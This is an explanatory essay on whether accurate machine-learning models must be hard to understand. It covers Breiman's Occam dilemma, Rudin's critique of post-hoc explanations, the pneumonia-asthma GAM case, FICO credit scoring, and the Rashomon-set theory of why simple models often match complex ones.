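# Model accuracy versus understandability, and whether accurate models can be verified

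## The claimed trade-off and the two replies to it

A machine-learning model is a prediction rule that a computer has fitted to past examples. Some models, such as a points score or a flowchart with a dozen questions, are short enough for a person to work through by hand. Others combine thousands or billions of numbers, and nobody, not even their makers, can follow how they get from an input to an output. Many researchers hold that a model can be easy to understand or highly accurate, but rarely both.

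In *Statistical Modeling*, the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman (2001) compared two ways of predicting survival, using data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, was wrong about 17.4% of the patients held back from fitting. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer, was wrong about 12.3%. Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong about 21% of the time. Doctors can read a logistic regression but not a combination of fifty trees, and Breiman's biostatistician friends told him that doctors would pick the model they could read.

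### Accuracy, understanding and verification

Accuracy is how well a model's outputs match the truth on data it wasn't trained on. Breiman measured it by the error rate. Another common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A model is called interpretable, or understandable, if a person can follow its own workings, and opaque, or more often a black box, if people cannot. No definition separates the two in every case. The Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that none can, because what counts as readable depends on the field and the reader. Writers use the term "explainability" even less consistently. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability"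 and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, reserve it for connecting a model's workings to what a science already knows, while many other writers use it as a synonym for interpretability.

Verification means showing that a model meets a specification, a precise statement of what the model must or must not do. It does not require anyone to understand the model. The term covers four activities that provide very different kinds of assurance.

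Formal verification is mathematical proof that a specification holds for every input in a stated range. For a hepatitis model, the specification might be that a worse result on a certain blood test never lowers the predicted risk of death for any patient aged 20 to 80. The proof would not cover patients outside that age range, and it could not establish that the specification was the right one.

Testing on held-out data gives a statistical estimate of a model's error rate. Breiman got his 12.3% error rate by averaging 100 runs, each time holding back a random tenth of the patients. An error rate near 12% measured on 155 people has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and it applies only to patients who resemble those 155.

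Evidence from use comes from running the model in a clinical trial or in ordinary service and counting what happens. This captures effects that no stored data set contains, such as doctors ignoring a correct warning. But it is slow, and any faults in the model can harm people in the meantime.

Another option is to leave the model unverified and check each of its answers. This works where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, anyone with a calculator can check two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them. It works poorly for a hepatitis prognosis, because the only way to check one is to wait and see what happens to the patient.

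### How Breiman stated the trade-off and DARPA drew it

Breiman called the conflict the Occam dilemma, after the old advice to prefer simple explanations. "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," he wrote. His main example was the decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that he had worked on since the 1970s. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and supported the grade with his late-1970s study of delays in Colorado's criminal courts. He grew a large tree from the court records and explained it to the state's judges. One branch separated out District N, where cases took longer. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had known those guys in District N were dragging their feet.

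For prediction, trees got a B. A random forest grows 50 or 100 of them, each on a slightly altered copy of the data and with some randomness in which variables it may use, and takes a vote. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He ran both methods on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. Five of them show how much the gain varied:

| Data set | Single tree, error | Random forest, error |
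|---|---|---|
| Letters (26 classes) | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| DNA | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

The forest removed almost three quarters of the errors on the letters data but only about one in twenty-five on the diabetes data, which is little reason to give up a readable model. Breiman's own figures therefore support a tendency with exceptions, and he used the word "generally" when he stated the dilemma.

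He advised people to go for accuracy first, rather than settle for the readable model, and then try to understand why the accurate model works.

Fifteen years later, in August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, opened a programme on explainable AI. The funding call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and named deep learning as typical of the accurate methods and decision trees as typical of the explainable ones. A day later the programme's manager, David Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective applicants a chart of familiar families of methods, with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other.

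The chart was correctly labelled "notional". Rudin points out that no data went into it and that neither axis has a scale. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree program with a 2018 deep network and conclude that readable models are less accurate. In DARPA's defence, the chart described a problem it wanted to solve. The agency expected to pay eight to twelve teams between $800,000 and $2 million a year each to build models that were easier to explain and performed about as well.

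The chart spread more widely than its label. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) reprinted it as an example of the belief in an inherent trade-off, and Rudin wrote in 2018 that every recent review she knew of implied that the trade-off generally occurs. It is hard to tell how much the chart contributed to this belief, because papers from 2011 and 2015 had already taken the trade-off for granted.

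### The argument from a restricted class

There is a real argument behind the belief, and it takes one line. Let H be the set of all models that a learning program might return, and let I be the subset that people judge interpretable. Write R(h) for the chance that model h is wrong about a new case, and R\*(H) for the lowest such chance achieved by any model in H. Every model in I is also in H, so

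R\*(H) ≤ R\*(I).

The larger class contains the smaller one, so its best model is at least as good as the best model in the smaller class. Dziugaite and colleagues make the argument in this form because it works for any definition of "interpretable", as long as someone can sort models into interpretable and uninterpretable without looking at the training data.

The inequality allows a tie, however. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a paper on trade-offs in machine learning, states that a trade-off arises exactly when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. The accuracy then lost is the "price" of interpretability. Whether any accuracy is lost depends on the problem and cannot be determined from the inequality alone.

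A bigger gap opens because R\* describes the best model in a class, and no learning program can be sure of finding that model. The program sees a finite sample and typically returns whichever model makes the fewest mistakes on it. The error of the model it returns therefore has two parts:

error of the model found = R\*(H) + (error of the model found − R\*(H)).

The first part is the approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the class. The second is the estimation error, which is the extra error from picking a worse model in the class. Some models look better on the sample than they really are, by chance, and choosing one of them is called overfitting. A larger class has more models that could look better by chance.

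The size of the danger has a bound. Let g be the largest difference, over all models in the class, between a model's error on the sample and its true error. The true error of the model found is at most its sample error plus g. Its sample error is no higher than that of the truly best model, because the program chose the lowest. And the best model's sample error is at most R\*(H) plus g. So the model found is at most 2g worse than the best. With probability 1 − δ, g itself is at most of the order of

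√((d + log(1/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of training cases and d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Restricting H to I can only lower d or leave it alone.

Restriction therefore raises the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, and often lowers the estimation error. Suppose the best model in H is wrong 10% of the time, but the program, short of data, finds one that is wrong 16% of the time. The best interpretable model is wrong 12% of the time, and the program finds one that is wrong 14% of the time. The program then does better with the interpretable class, although the inequality still holds. The bound is only an upper limit, so a smaller class is not guaranteed to do better. With enough data, the estimation error shrinks towards zero in both classes, and the comparison depends on which class contains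 the better model.

In Breiman's hepatitis results, restricting a model to fewer variables sometimes lowered its error and sometimes raised it. Logistic regression had an error of 15.7% using only variable 12, compared with 17.4% using all 19 variables. Breiman chose variable 12 using data from the same patients, so the 15.7% is somewhat optimistic. Logistic regression on variables 7 and 11, which had the two largest standardised weights, did worse, at 22.9%. The forest's error also rose, from 12.3% to 14.3%, when Breiman restricted it to variable 12.

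A readable model can also be as accurate as an unreadable one but take too much computing time to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the textbook example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions joined by "and". Such rules are easy to read, but no efficient method can reliably learn them in this form unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Learning becomes efficient if the program can instead write its answer as one long list of three-way "or" clauses. With 20 conditions, though, there are up to 64,000 clauses to choose from, and few people would call the result readable.

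### Why explaining the model afterwards does not settle it

Breiman's advice to predict first and understand later suggests a way to avoid the dispute by keeping the accurate black box and adding an explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training. Often it is a second, simpler model fitted to the first one's outputs. DARPA's call listed this among its strategies as "model induction".

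Rudin objects that if the explanation matches the black box on every input, it is a readable model that does the same job, so the black box is unnecessary. If it matches on only some inputs, say 90% of them, it misdescribes what the black box does on the rest, and the user usually cannot tell which inputs those are.

Agreement on outputs is not enough either, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a simple explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone. The explanation given to a defendant would then be race, which the original model never used. She thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary risk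 tool that US courts use. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin answers that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the formula is secret.

Other explanations are faithful but convey almost no information. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, although the first is presented as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the second as evidence for "transverse flute".

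Rudin then concludes that if people cannot trust the explanation, they cannot trust the black box. That inference seems hasty, because a bad explanation doesn't make the model less accurate, and tests or trials might still show that the model works. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that approximate explanations can improve clinicians' practical understanding of a system and raise the combined accuracy of doctor and machine. This may be true, and a trial could measure it. But an explanation can be useful without showing that the model meets any specification, and an explanation that fails in unknown places cannot show that.

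### Two replies

One reply is that people usually do not have to choose between accuracy and understandability. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, meaning that it does not hold as a rule. She allows that some applications may need a black box, though in 2018 she had not yet found one among high-stakes decisions. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) limits the claim to noisy problems, where identical inputs can have different outcomes, as with loan defaults or rearrests, and supports it with experiments and a mathematical argument. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate in vision and language, where the input mostly determines the right answer. On this view, anyone who wants to use a black box for a serious decision should first have to look for a readable model that performs as well, and Rudin has suggested making this a legal requirement.

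The other reply accepts that the most accurate model may be one that nobody understands, but denies that this makes it unfit for use. On this view, people need to know how the model behaves, and they can establish that without knowing how it works inside, much as medicine relies on trials for drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Engineers can prove that a network never gives certain dangerous outputs, estimate its error rate on new cases, run it under supervision before relying on it, or add simpler systems that catch its mistakes. Insisting on a less accurate model because it is readable would then mean accepting avoidable errors, which in a hospital means avoidable harm. Instead of understanding the model, someone has to specify in advance what it must do, precisely enough for a proof or test to check it.

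## Pneumonia risk: a readable model that exposed a dangerous rule

In the mid-1990s the Cost-Effective Health Care project, a group of doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh, wanted to treat people with mild pneumonia at home. Hospital treatment cost roughly twenty times as much, and doctors already treated about 70% of American pneumonia patients at home. But 11% of the hospital patients in the group's data died, so sending the wrong person home could be fatal. The group set out to build a model that doctors could use to identify low-risk patients.

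In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. They fitted each model to 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The models could use 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma.

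The researchers used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, whichever model they used. The eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other, and the researchers estimated that distinguishing the other models from logistic regression would take a further study of about 450,000 patients on average. The models differed far more in size. The smallest in numerical terms used nine variables and ten fitted numbers, while the neural network used all 46 variables and about 600 numbers.

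So the neural network's lead, which later accounts stress, was small on these patients. It looks larger in a second data set, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used to predict death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care. They fitted eleven models to 1,601 patients and tested them on 686. The best neural network had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression. But a set of if-then rules reached 0.851, not significantly worse than the network. Logistic regression also reached 0.828 when fitted to only 1,200 of the patients, so the wide gap may be partly due to how the 0.774 model selected its variables.

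### The asthma rule

The group decided against using the neural network on patients because of what they learned from the rule-learning program. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how that program worked. It searched the records for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and the blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, predict low risk", and a second program chose a subset that made few serious mistakes. The resulting models had between 90 and 427 rules, which is a lot to take in, but a doctor could read any one rule and object to it.

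The project's own papers do not mention the dangerous rule. The account comes from Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the neural network and later joined Microsoft. Caruana (2017) says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the program one night produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the group asked them about the rule at the next meeting.

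The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals treated asthmatic patients as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing, so they probably sought help sooner. Faster and more intensive care brought their death rate below that of other patients. Using this pattern to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

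The neural network had learned from the same records, so it had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The group knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthmatic patients from the training data, but worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also get especially attentive care, and the network might rate pregnancy as protective. The group used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was a single negative weight, which anyone could change to zero or a positive number.

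### Why testing on held-out patients rewarded the error

The 4,352 test patients were a random sample of the same hospital patients. The asthmatics among them had received the same fast, intensive care and survived at the same high rate. A model that rated them low-risk was therefore correct about them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8% of asthmatic patients die in hospital, against 11% of other patients, and that 20% of the asthmatics would die if doctors sent them home. One model predicts 8% for asthmatics and another predicts 20%. The first scores better on held-out records because its prediction matches the recorded death rate, but a doctor deciding whom to send home needs the second. The test measures the chance of death *given the care that patients received*, while the decision depends on the chance of death *at home*. More records of the same kind would not fix this, because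 they would only give a more precise estimate of the chance of death with that care.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that they were assuming a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for patients with asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be the cleanest remedy, but the researchers rejected it as unethical because some very ill people would end up at home.

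The 2005 study has the same gap. At one setting, the neural network would have assigned 394 of the 686 test patients to home treatment. Five of them (1.3%) had a bad outcome, compared with five of the 280 patients (1.8%) whom doctors had treated at home. The lower rate doesn't establish an improvement, because 132 of the network's 394 patients had been in hospital and, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how they would have done without it.

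A tester could easily have found the asthma error without a readable model, by switching the asthma entry in each patient's record from "no" to "yes" and checking whether the network's predicted risk fell. "Asthma never lowers the predicted risk" is a good specification for an opaque model, but nobody had thought to write it down until the rule learner produced a rule that asthma lowers risk. In this case, the readable model was most useful as a source of specifications.

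### A model made of curves

Twenty years later Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM draws one curve for each variable, reads off a number from each curve, and adds the numbers up. Their version also has terms for pairs of variables:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

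Here p is the predicted chance of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is the curve for a single variable xⱼ, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables, which a heat map can display. The left-hand side is the log odds of death, which is 0 when p is 50% and about −2.2 when p is 10%. Adding 1 to it multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the model is a logistic regression.

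The curves come from a procedure called boosting, which the colorectal cancer study *Towards a metagenomics machine learning interpretable model* describes step by step. All the curves start flat. The program takes the first variable, say age, and fits a very small decision tree to the model's current errors, using only age. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve and recalculates the errors. It then does the same for each of the other variables, and repeats the whole cycle thousands of times. Because each step is tiny, the order of the variables hardly matters. A tree that splits patients by age produces a curve shaped like a staircase, and thousands of these can add up to almost any shape, including one with sudden jumps.

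After fitting the single-variable curves, Caruana and colleagues' program ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error each pair explained, and kept ten, for a total of 56 terms. They repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the spread between resamples to draw error bars. They then shifted each curve so that its average over the training patients was zero. The explainable boosting machine, part of the open-source package InterpretML, is a widely used program of this kind.

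In the pneumonia model, the age curve sits at −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The asthma graph has two points, and the one for "yes" is lower. The new model had learned the old pattern, as it should have, but this time people could see it in the graph.

The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious for the same reason, since both conditions appeared to protect patients. Caruana later added heart disease as another example. The rule learner had missed these patterns, but Caruana believes the 1990s network had learned them, which would mean the group was right to fear errors it had not seen. The heart-rate graph revealed a fault in the records. For 91% of patients, the database recorded heart rate as zero, which meant either "normal" or "not measured", and it contained no heart rates between 40 and 120.

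### Adding up one patient's risk

Caruana and colleagues also built a much larger model to predict whether a patient leaving hospital will be readmitted within 30 days. They fitted it to 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013, using 3,956 variables per patient. About 8.9% of patients were readmitted, which corresponds to a baseline score of −2.32. The table shows how one high-risk patient's score adds up, starting with the six terms that raised it most.

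| Term | Adds | Running total | Chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.32 | 9% |
| 40 hospital stays ever | +0.31 | −2.01 | 12% |
| 19 stays in the last 12 months | +0.30 | −1.71 | 15% |
| 10 stays in the last 6 months | +0.28 | −1.43 | 19% |
| 4 stays in the last 3 months | +0.21 | −1.22 | 23% |
| Large doses of amoxicillin (an antibiotic) | +0.20 | −1.02 | 27% |
| Large doses of verapamil (a heart drug) | +0.19 | −0.83 | 30% |
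| All other terms | +3.46 | +2.63 | 93% |

The sum is exact, and in principle anyone can check it. But the six biggest terms raise this patient's predicted risk only from 9% to 30%. The other terms raise it to 93%, and since none of them adds more than 0.19, at least 19 must contribute. The full model has over 4,400 terms. A doctor can follow any one of them and see which matter most for a given patient, but nobody will read them all. A doctor could read all 56 graphs of the pneumonia model in an afternoon.

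### What readability cost in accuracy

On these two problems it cost next to nothing. Caruana and colleagues compared five methods by AUC on held-out patients:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

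The last two methods are opaque. The table leaves out the old neural network. Caruana and colleagues put its score about 0.02 above logistic regression's on the pneumonia data, so it was roughly level with the best GAM.

I would not read much into the order of the pneumonia scores. The test set has 451 deaths, so an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparing models on the same patients is somewhat more precise, but the GAM's lead over the boosted trees could still be luck. The readmission scores are much more precise, with a standard error around 0.003. On readmission, the GAM with pairs ties with boosted trees and clearly beats logistic regression.

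Most of the GAM's gain over logistic regression on the pneumonia data seems to come from the shape of its curves. The regression used ranges that doctors had chosen in the 1990s, such as ages 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues gave their GAM the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. Two hospital data sets are too few to show how often readable models match the accuracy of less readable ones. Researchers have since studied this question on many more data sets, including credit records.

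### Editing the asthma curve

An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma graph, so that asthma neither raises nor lowers the score. Because every graph averages zero, deleting one leaves the overall level of predicted risk about the same. The expert can instead redraw the graph so that asthma raises the score. For example, putting the "yes" point 0.5 above the "no" point would multiply an asthmatic patient's predicted odds of death by about 1.6.

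Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, says that suspect variables such as asthma must stay in the data. The likely reason is that asthma goes together with other findings, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. If asthma were left out, the curves for those findings would absorb part of its falsely protective effect, which would then be harder to see. It is better to let the pattern collect in the asthma graph and then remove it.

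Removing the asthma pattern should slightly lower the model's accuracy on held-out patients, because the pattern is real in the hospital records. Caruana and colleagues give no AUC for an edited model. The records also can't be used to determine how much risk the edited model should assign to asthma, because they contain no asthmatics treated at home, so the expert has to set that number from medical knowledge. Whether the model needs editing at all depends on its use. Caruana points out that an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the original.

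### Can the curves be trusted?

A readable curve shows exactly how the model uses a variable. For several reasons, it may not show how the variable affects patients, although people naturally read it that way.

Some of the model's variables overlap. In the readmission example, the four stays in the last three months are also among the ten in the last six months and the nineteen in the last year. The model has to divide the credit among four closely related curves, and other divisions might predict almost as well. Caruana and colleagues accept that adding or removing a variable would change the curves of the others.

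Even the direction of an estimated effect can depend on which terms a model contains. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), a study of children in coastal Virginia, found that sulphur dioxide appeared to protect against asthma attacks in a simple linear model. When the model included terms for pairs of exposures, the pollutant's estimated relative risk was 10% higher and the apparent protection disappeared, possibly because of interactions with temperature and nitrogen dioxide. A GAM without pair terms could go wrong in the same way, although neither of the study's two models was a GAM.

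Adding pairs makes the model harder to read, because a heat map is harder to read than a curve. *BAM* (2026) argues that pair terms can take shapes so complicated that the whole model becomes hard to interpret, and it restricts each one to an ellipse. The same model can also be drawn in more than one way, since part of the effect of age can go in either the age curve or the heat map for age and cancer without changing the predictions. Caruana settles this by convention, with the program putting as much as it can into the single curves and only the remainder into the pairs. That makes the graphs easier to read, but it also means that someone who edits a curve should check the pair terms for the same variable.

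Different fitting methods also produce different curves from the same patients. The older method for fitting a GAM uses splines, which are smooth by construction. On the pneumonia data, splines gave a gently rising age curve, while boosted trees produced small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop in risk after 100. Caruana and colleagues argue that the boosted version predicts better, so its extra detail is probably real. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) also prefers boosted trees for patient risk, arguing that splines and neural networks miss sudden jumps.

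I find this reply only partly convincing. Better overall accuracy is evidence that much of the detail is real, but not that any particular jump is. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the drop after age 100 comes from having so few patients that old. They suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and they cannot explain the one at 86 with any confidence. A jump can also be real but result from doctors treating people differently on either side of a threshold, which is the same problem as with asthma.

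The most serious difficulty arises when the data leave out a cause. With asthma, the missing variable was the intensity of care. Weld and Bansal, in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), expect that a model refitted with this variable would show asthma raising the risk of death. That seems right, but it would not fully solve the doctor's problem. To use such a model for admissions, the doctor would need to predict how an asthmatic would fare with little care, and the records contain few such patients, if any.

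The error in the asthma curve was also unusually easy to catch, because the curve sloped the wrong way, showing a lower risk for patients with asthma. Suppose that intensive care also saves many pneumonia patients with cancer. The cancer curve would still show a higher risk, but it would understate the risk those patients would face if sent home. A doctor would approve the graph because it matched what she expected.

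Finding errors of that kind requires evidence from patients whose treatment the model has influenced. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed randomly choosing which doctors see the model's predictions, leaving treatment decisions to the doctors, and comparing how their patients do. This would provide the evidence without sending very ill people home at random. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues cited a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Caruana and colleagues tested their readable model only on stored records.

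## Credit scoring: why simple models often match complex ones

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, the American company behind the FICO score, wrote one of several comments published with Breiman's 2001 paper. He shared Breiman's enthusiasm for algorithmic methods but said people could use them "without suffering the Occam dilemma". He suggested medium-sized decision trees with a GAM in each leaf, so that each group of borrowers gets its own set of curves.

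Hoadley's evidence, as Rudin retells it, came from a scorecard, which awards points for each of a person's characteristics and adds them up. Versions with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on the test sample. He tried to improve the scorecard with small adjustments for particular groups, but none helped. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy problems.

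### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, held a public competition to predict from credit histories which borrowers would default. According to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report by the professional society INFORMS on a talk by Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they assumed that readable models could not be as accurate. Rudin's team built readable models anyway, including scoring systems short enough to fit on one slide, and matched the accuracy of the black boxes.

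*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article from the business school INSEAD, describes what appears to be one of these models. The model was just under 1% less accurate than an equivalent black box, and an average bank customer could understand it. Rudin also cites two later papers from her group that found no trade-off on newer FICO data.

A lender might still care about the difference, since a gap of one percentage point would mean 10,000 more wrong predictions on a million applications. Hoadley's scorecard may also be an exception, since its success was on one company's data. Rudin and her colleagues have therefore looked for a general reason why simple models should do well.

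### Many good models

Breiman's paper also describes how very different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crime differently, and used it to warn statisticians against inferring causes from whichever model they had fitted. Rudin uses the effect to explain why simple models often match complex ones. If a data set allows a great many good models, some of them are probably simple.

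Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this precise. Let H again be the set of all models that a learning program might return. Write R̂(h) for model h's error on the training data, and ĥ for the model with the lowest such error. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within a margin θ of the best:

Rashomon set = {h in H : R̂(h) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + θ}

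With θ = 0.01, a model belongs to the set if its error rate is at most one percentage point above the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in H that belong to this set.

Suppose H has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. If someone drew 526 models from H at random and called those the simple ones, the chance of including at least one good model would be over 99%. If only 0.1% of the models were good, the draw would have to include 5,156 models to give the same assurance. Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial, since nobody chooses simple models by lottery. Their main theorem replaces the lottery with three assumptions:

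- Every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that the two give similar outputs.
- A small change in a model's outputs changes its error only slightly.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models, and not only isolated ones.

Each neighbourhood then contains a simple model that is also in the Rashomon set. The set must therefore contain at least as many simple, accurate models as the number of separate neighbourhoods that fit inside it.

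Mathematicians have proved versions of the closeness assumption for many classes of functions. For example, any function with values between 0 and 1 lies within 0.05 of a function that takes only ten different values. The ten-valued function can still be unreadable, because the regions where it takes each value can have any shape. Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to check for the methods and data people use in practice.

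### What noise does to two models

Rudin and her colleagues think that large Rashomon sets come mainly from noise. Take a complex model that is right about 94% of noise-free labels and a simple one that is right about 90%. Now flip 25% of the labels at random. A model is right about a noisy label if it was right before and the label stayed the same, or if it was wrong before and the label flipped:

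complex model: 0.94 × 0.75 + 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.72

simple model: 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

The gap has shrunk from four points to two. In general, flipping a share ρ of the labels multiplies every gap between two models by 1 − 2ρ. With θ = 0.02, the Rashomon set now includes the simple model, which was outside it before the noise, and every other model that was within four points of the best.

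Noise also makes the remaining gap harder to detect. On 2,000 test cases, each noisy score has a standard error of about one point. If the two scores had come from separate samples, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

A paired comparison is more precise, because both models are tested on the same 2,000 cases and only the cases where they disagree affect the gap. If they disagree on 8% of cases, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6 points, with or without the noise, so a two-point gap is more than three standard errors wide. The noise narrowed the gap between the models, but a careful analyst would still see that the complex one was better.

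How much accuracy the simple model loses depends on where the noise comes from. One of two borrowers with identical records may lose his job. If all the noise is this kind of luck, nobody can expect to beat 75%, and the simple model loses two points. But if clerks recorded a quarter of the outcomes wrongly, the simple model is wrong about four more borrowers in every hundred, although the test shows a gap of only two. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy, and suspect that clerical errors account for some of this.

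### From noise to a simpler model

Semenova, Chen and colleagues also describe how noise leads analysts towards simpler models, in four steps.

1. Flipped labels make a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong about a share e of cases, the variance per case is e(1 − e). For the complex model above, it rises from 0.056 to 0.202.
2. Higher variance makes training scores less trustworthy. With probability 1 − δ, no model in the true Rashomon set (the set defined by true error instead of training error) has a true error that exceeds its training error by more than

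   (2/3n) log(N/δ) + √(2σ² log(N/δ) / n),

   where n is the number of training cases, N is the number of models in that set and σ² is the largest variance among them. An increase in σ² from 0.056 to 0.202 nearly doubles the second term.
3. The analyst checks the model on held-out data, finds that it does worse than it did in training, and switches to a simpler class of models. The researchers simulated this with CART trees on four data sets. As they added noise, the depth that did best on held-out data fell.
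4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is close to the best of that class. Each extra level of a decision tree adds bad trees faster than it adds good ones. Measurements on 19 data sets showed this pattern, and the researchers also proved it for trees under two assumptions that they consider realistic.

The researchers then tested the link between noise and the Rashomon set directly. On 12 data sets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels and used a program to list every near-best sparse tree of depth four. On average, the number of these trees rose as noise was added. The FICO and COMPAS data, which were noisy to begin with, had more near-best trees than cleaner data sets.

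This is a plausible account of what analysts see, but it doesn't prove that simple models match complex ones. A high fraction of good models in the simple class only means that many simple models perform nearly as well as the best *simple* model. Analysts can find out whether the best simple model rivals the best complex one by comparing them on held-out data, and the result depends on how much data there is. The square-root term in the bound halves each time the training data quadruple, so a lender with millions of records has much less reason to simplify.

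The two halves of the theory also measure error differently. The 2023 results mostly count right and wrong answers. The 2019 theorem requires an error measure that changes smoothly, which a count does not, because a tiny change in a score can turn a "yes" into a "no". Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is "mostly supported by experiments".

In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says her group has shown that, under very general conditions with noisy data, "simple models will perform as well as more complex models". The published theorems support the weaker claim that this will often happen.

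Analysts can check with little effort whether a simple model is worth looking for. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several unrelated methods, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large. Hoadley's scorecards and his colleague's network also performed similarly.

### Finding the simple model

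Even if a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find. Finding the best rule list, decision tree or scoring system with whole-number points can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. With only ten yes-or-no variables, there are about 19 trillion ways to arrange the questions in a full tree four levels deep.

CART, the 1984 program whose trees Breiman graded, uses a shortcut to build a tree. It picks the question that best separates the cases, splits them by their answers, and repeats this within each group. It then prunes branches that help too little, but it never goes back to change an earlier question.

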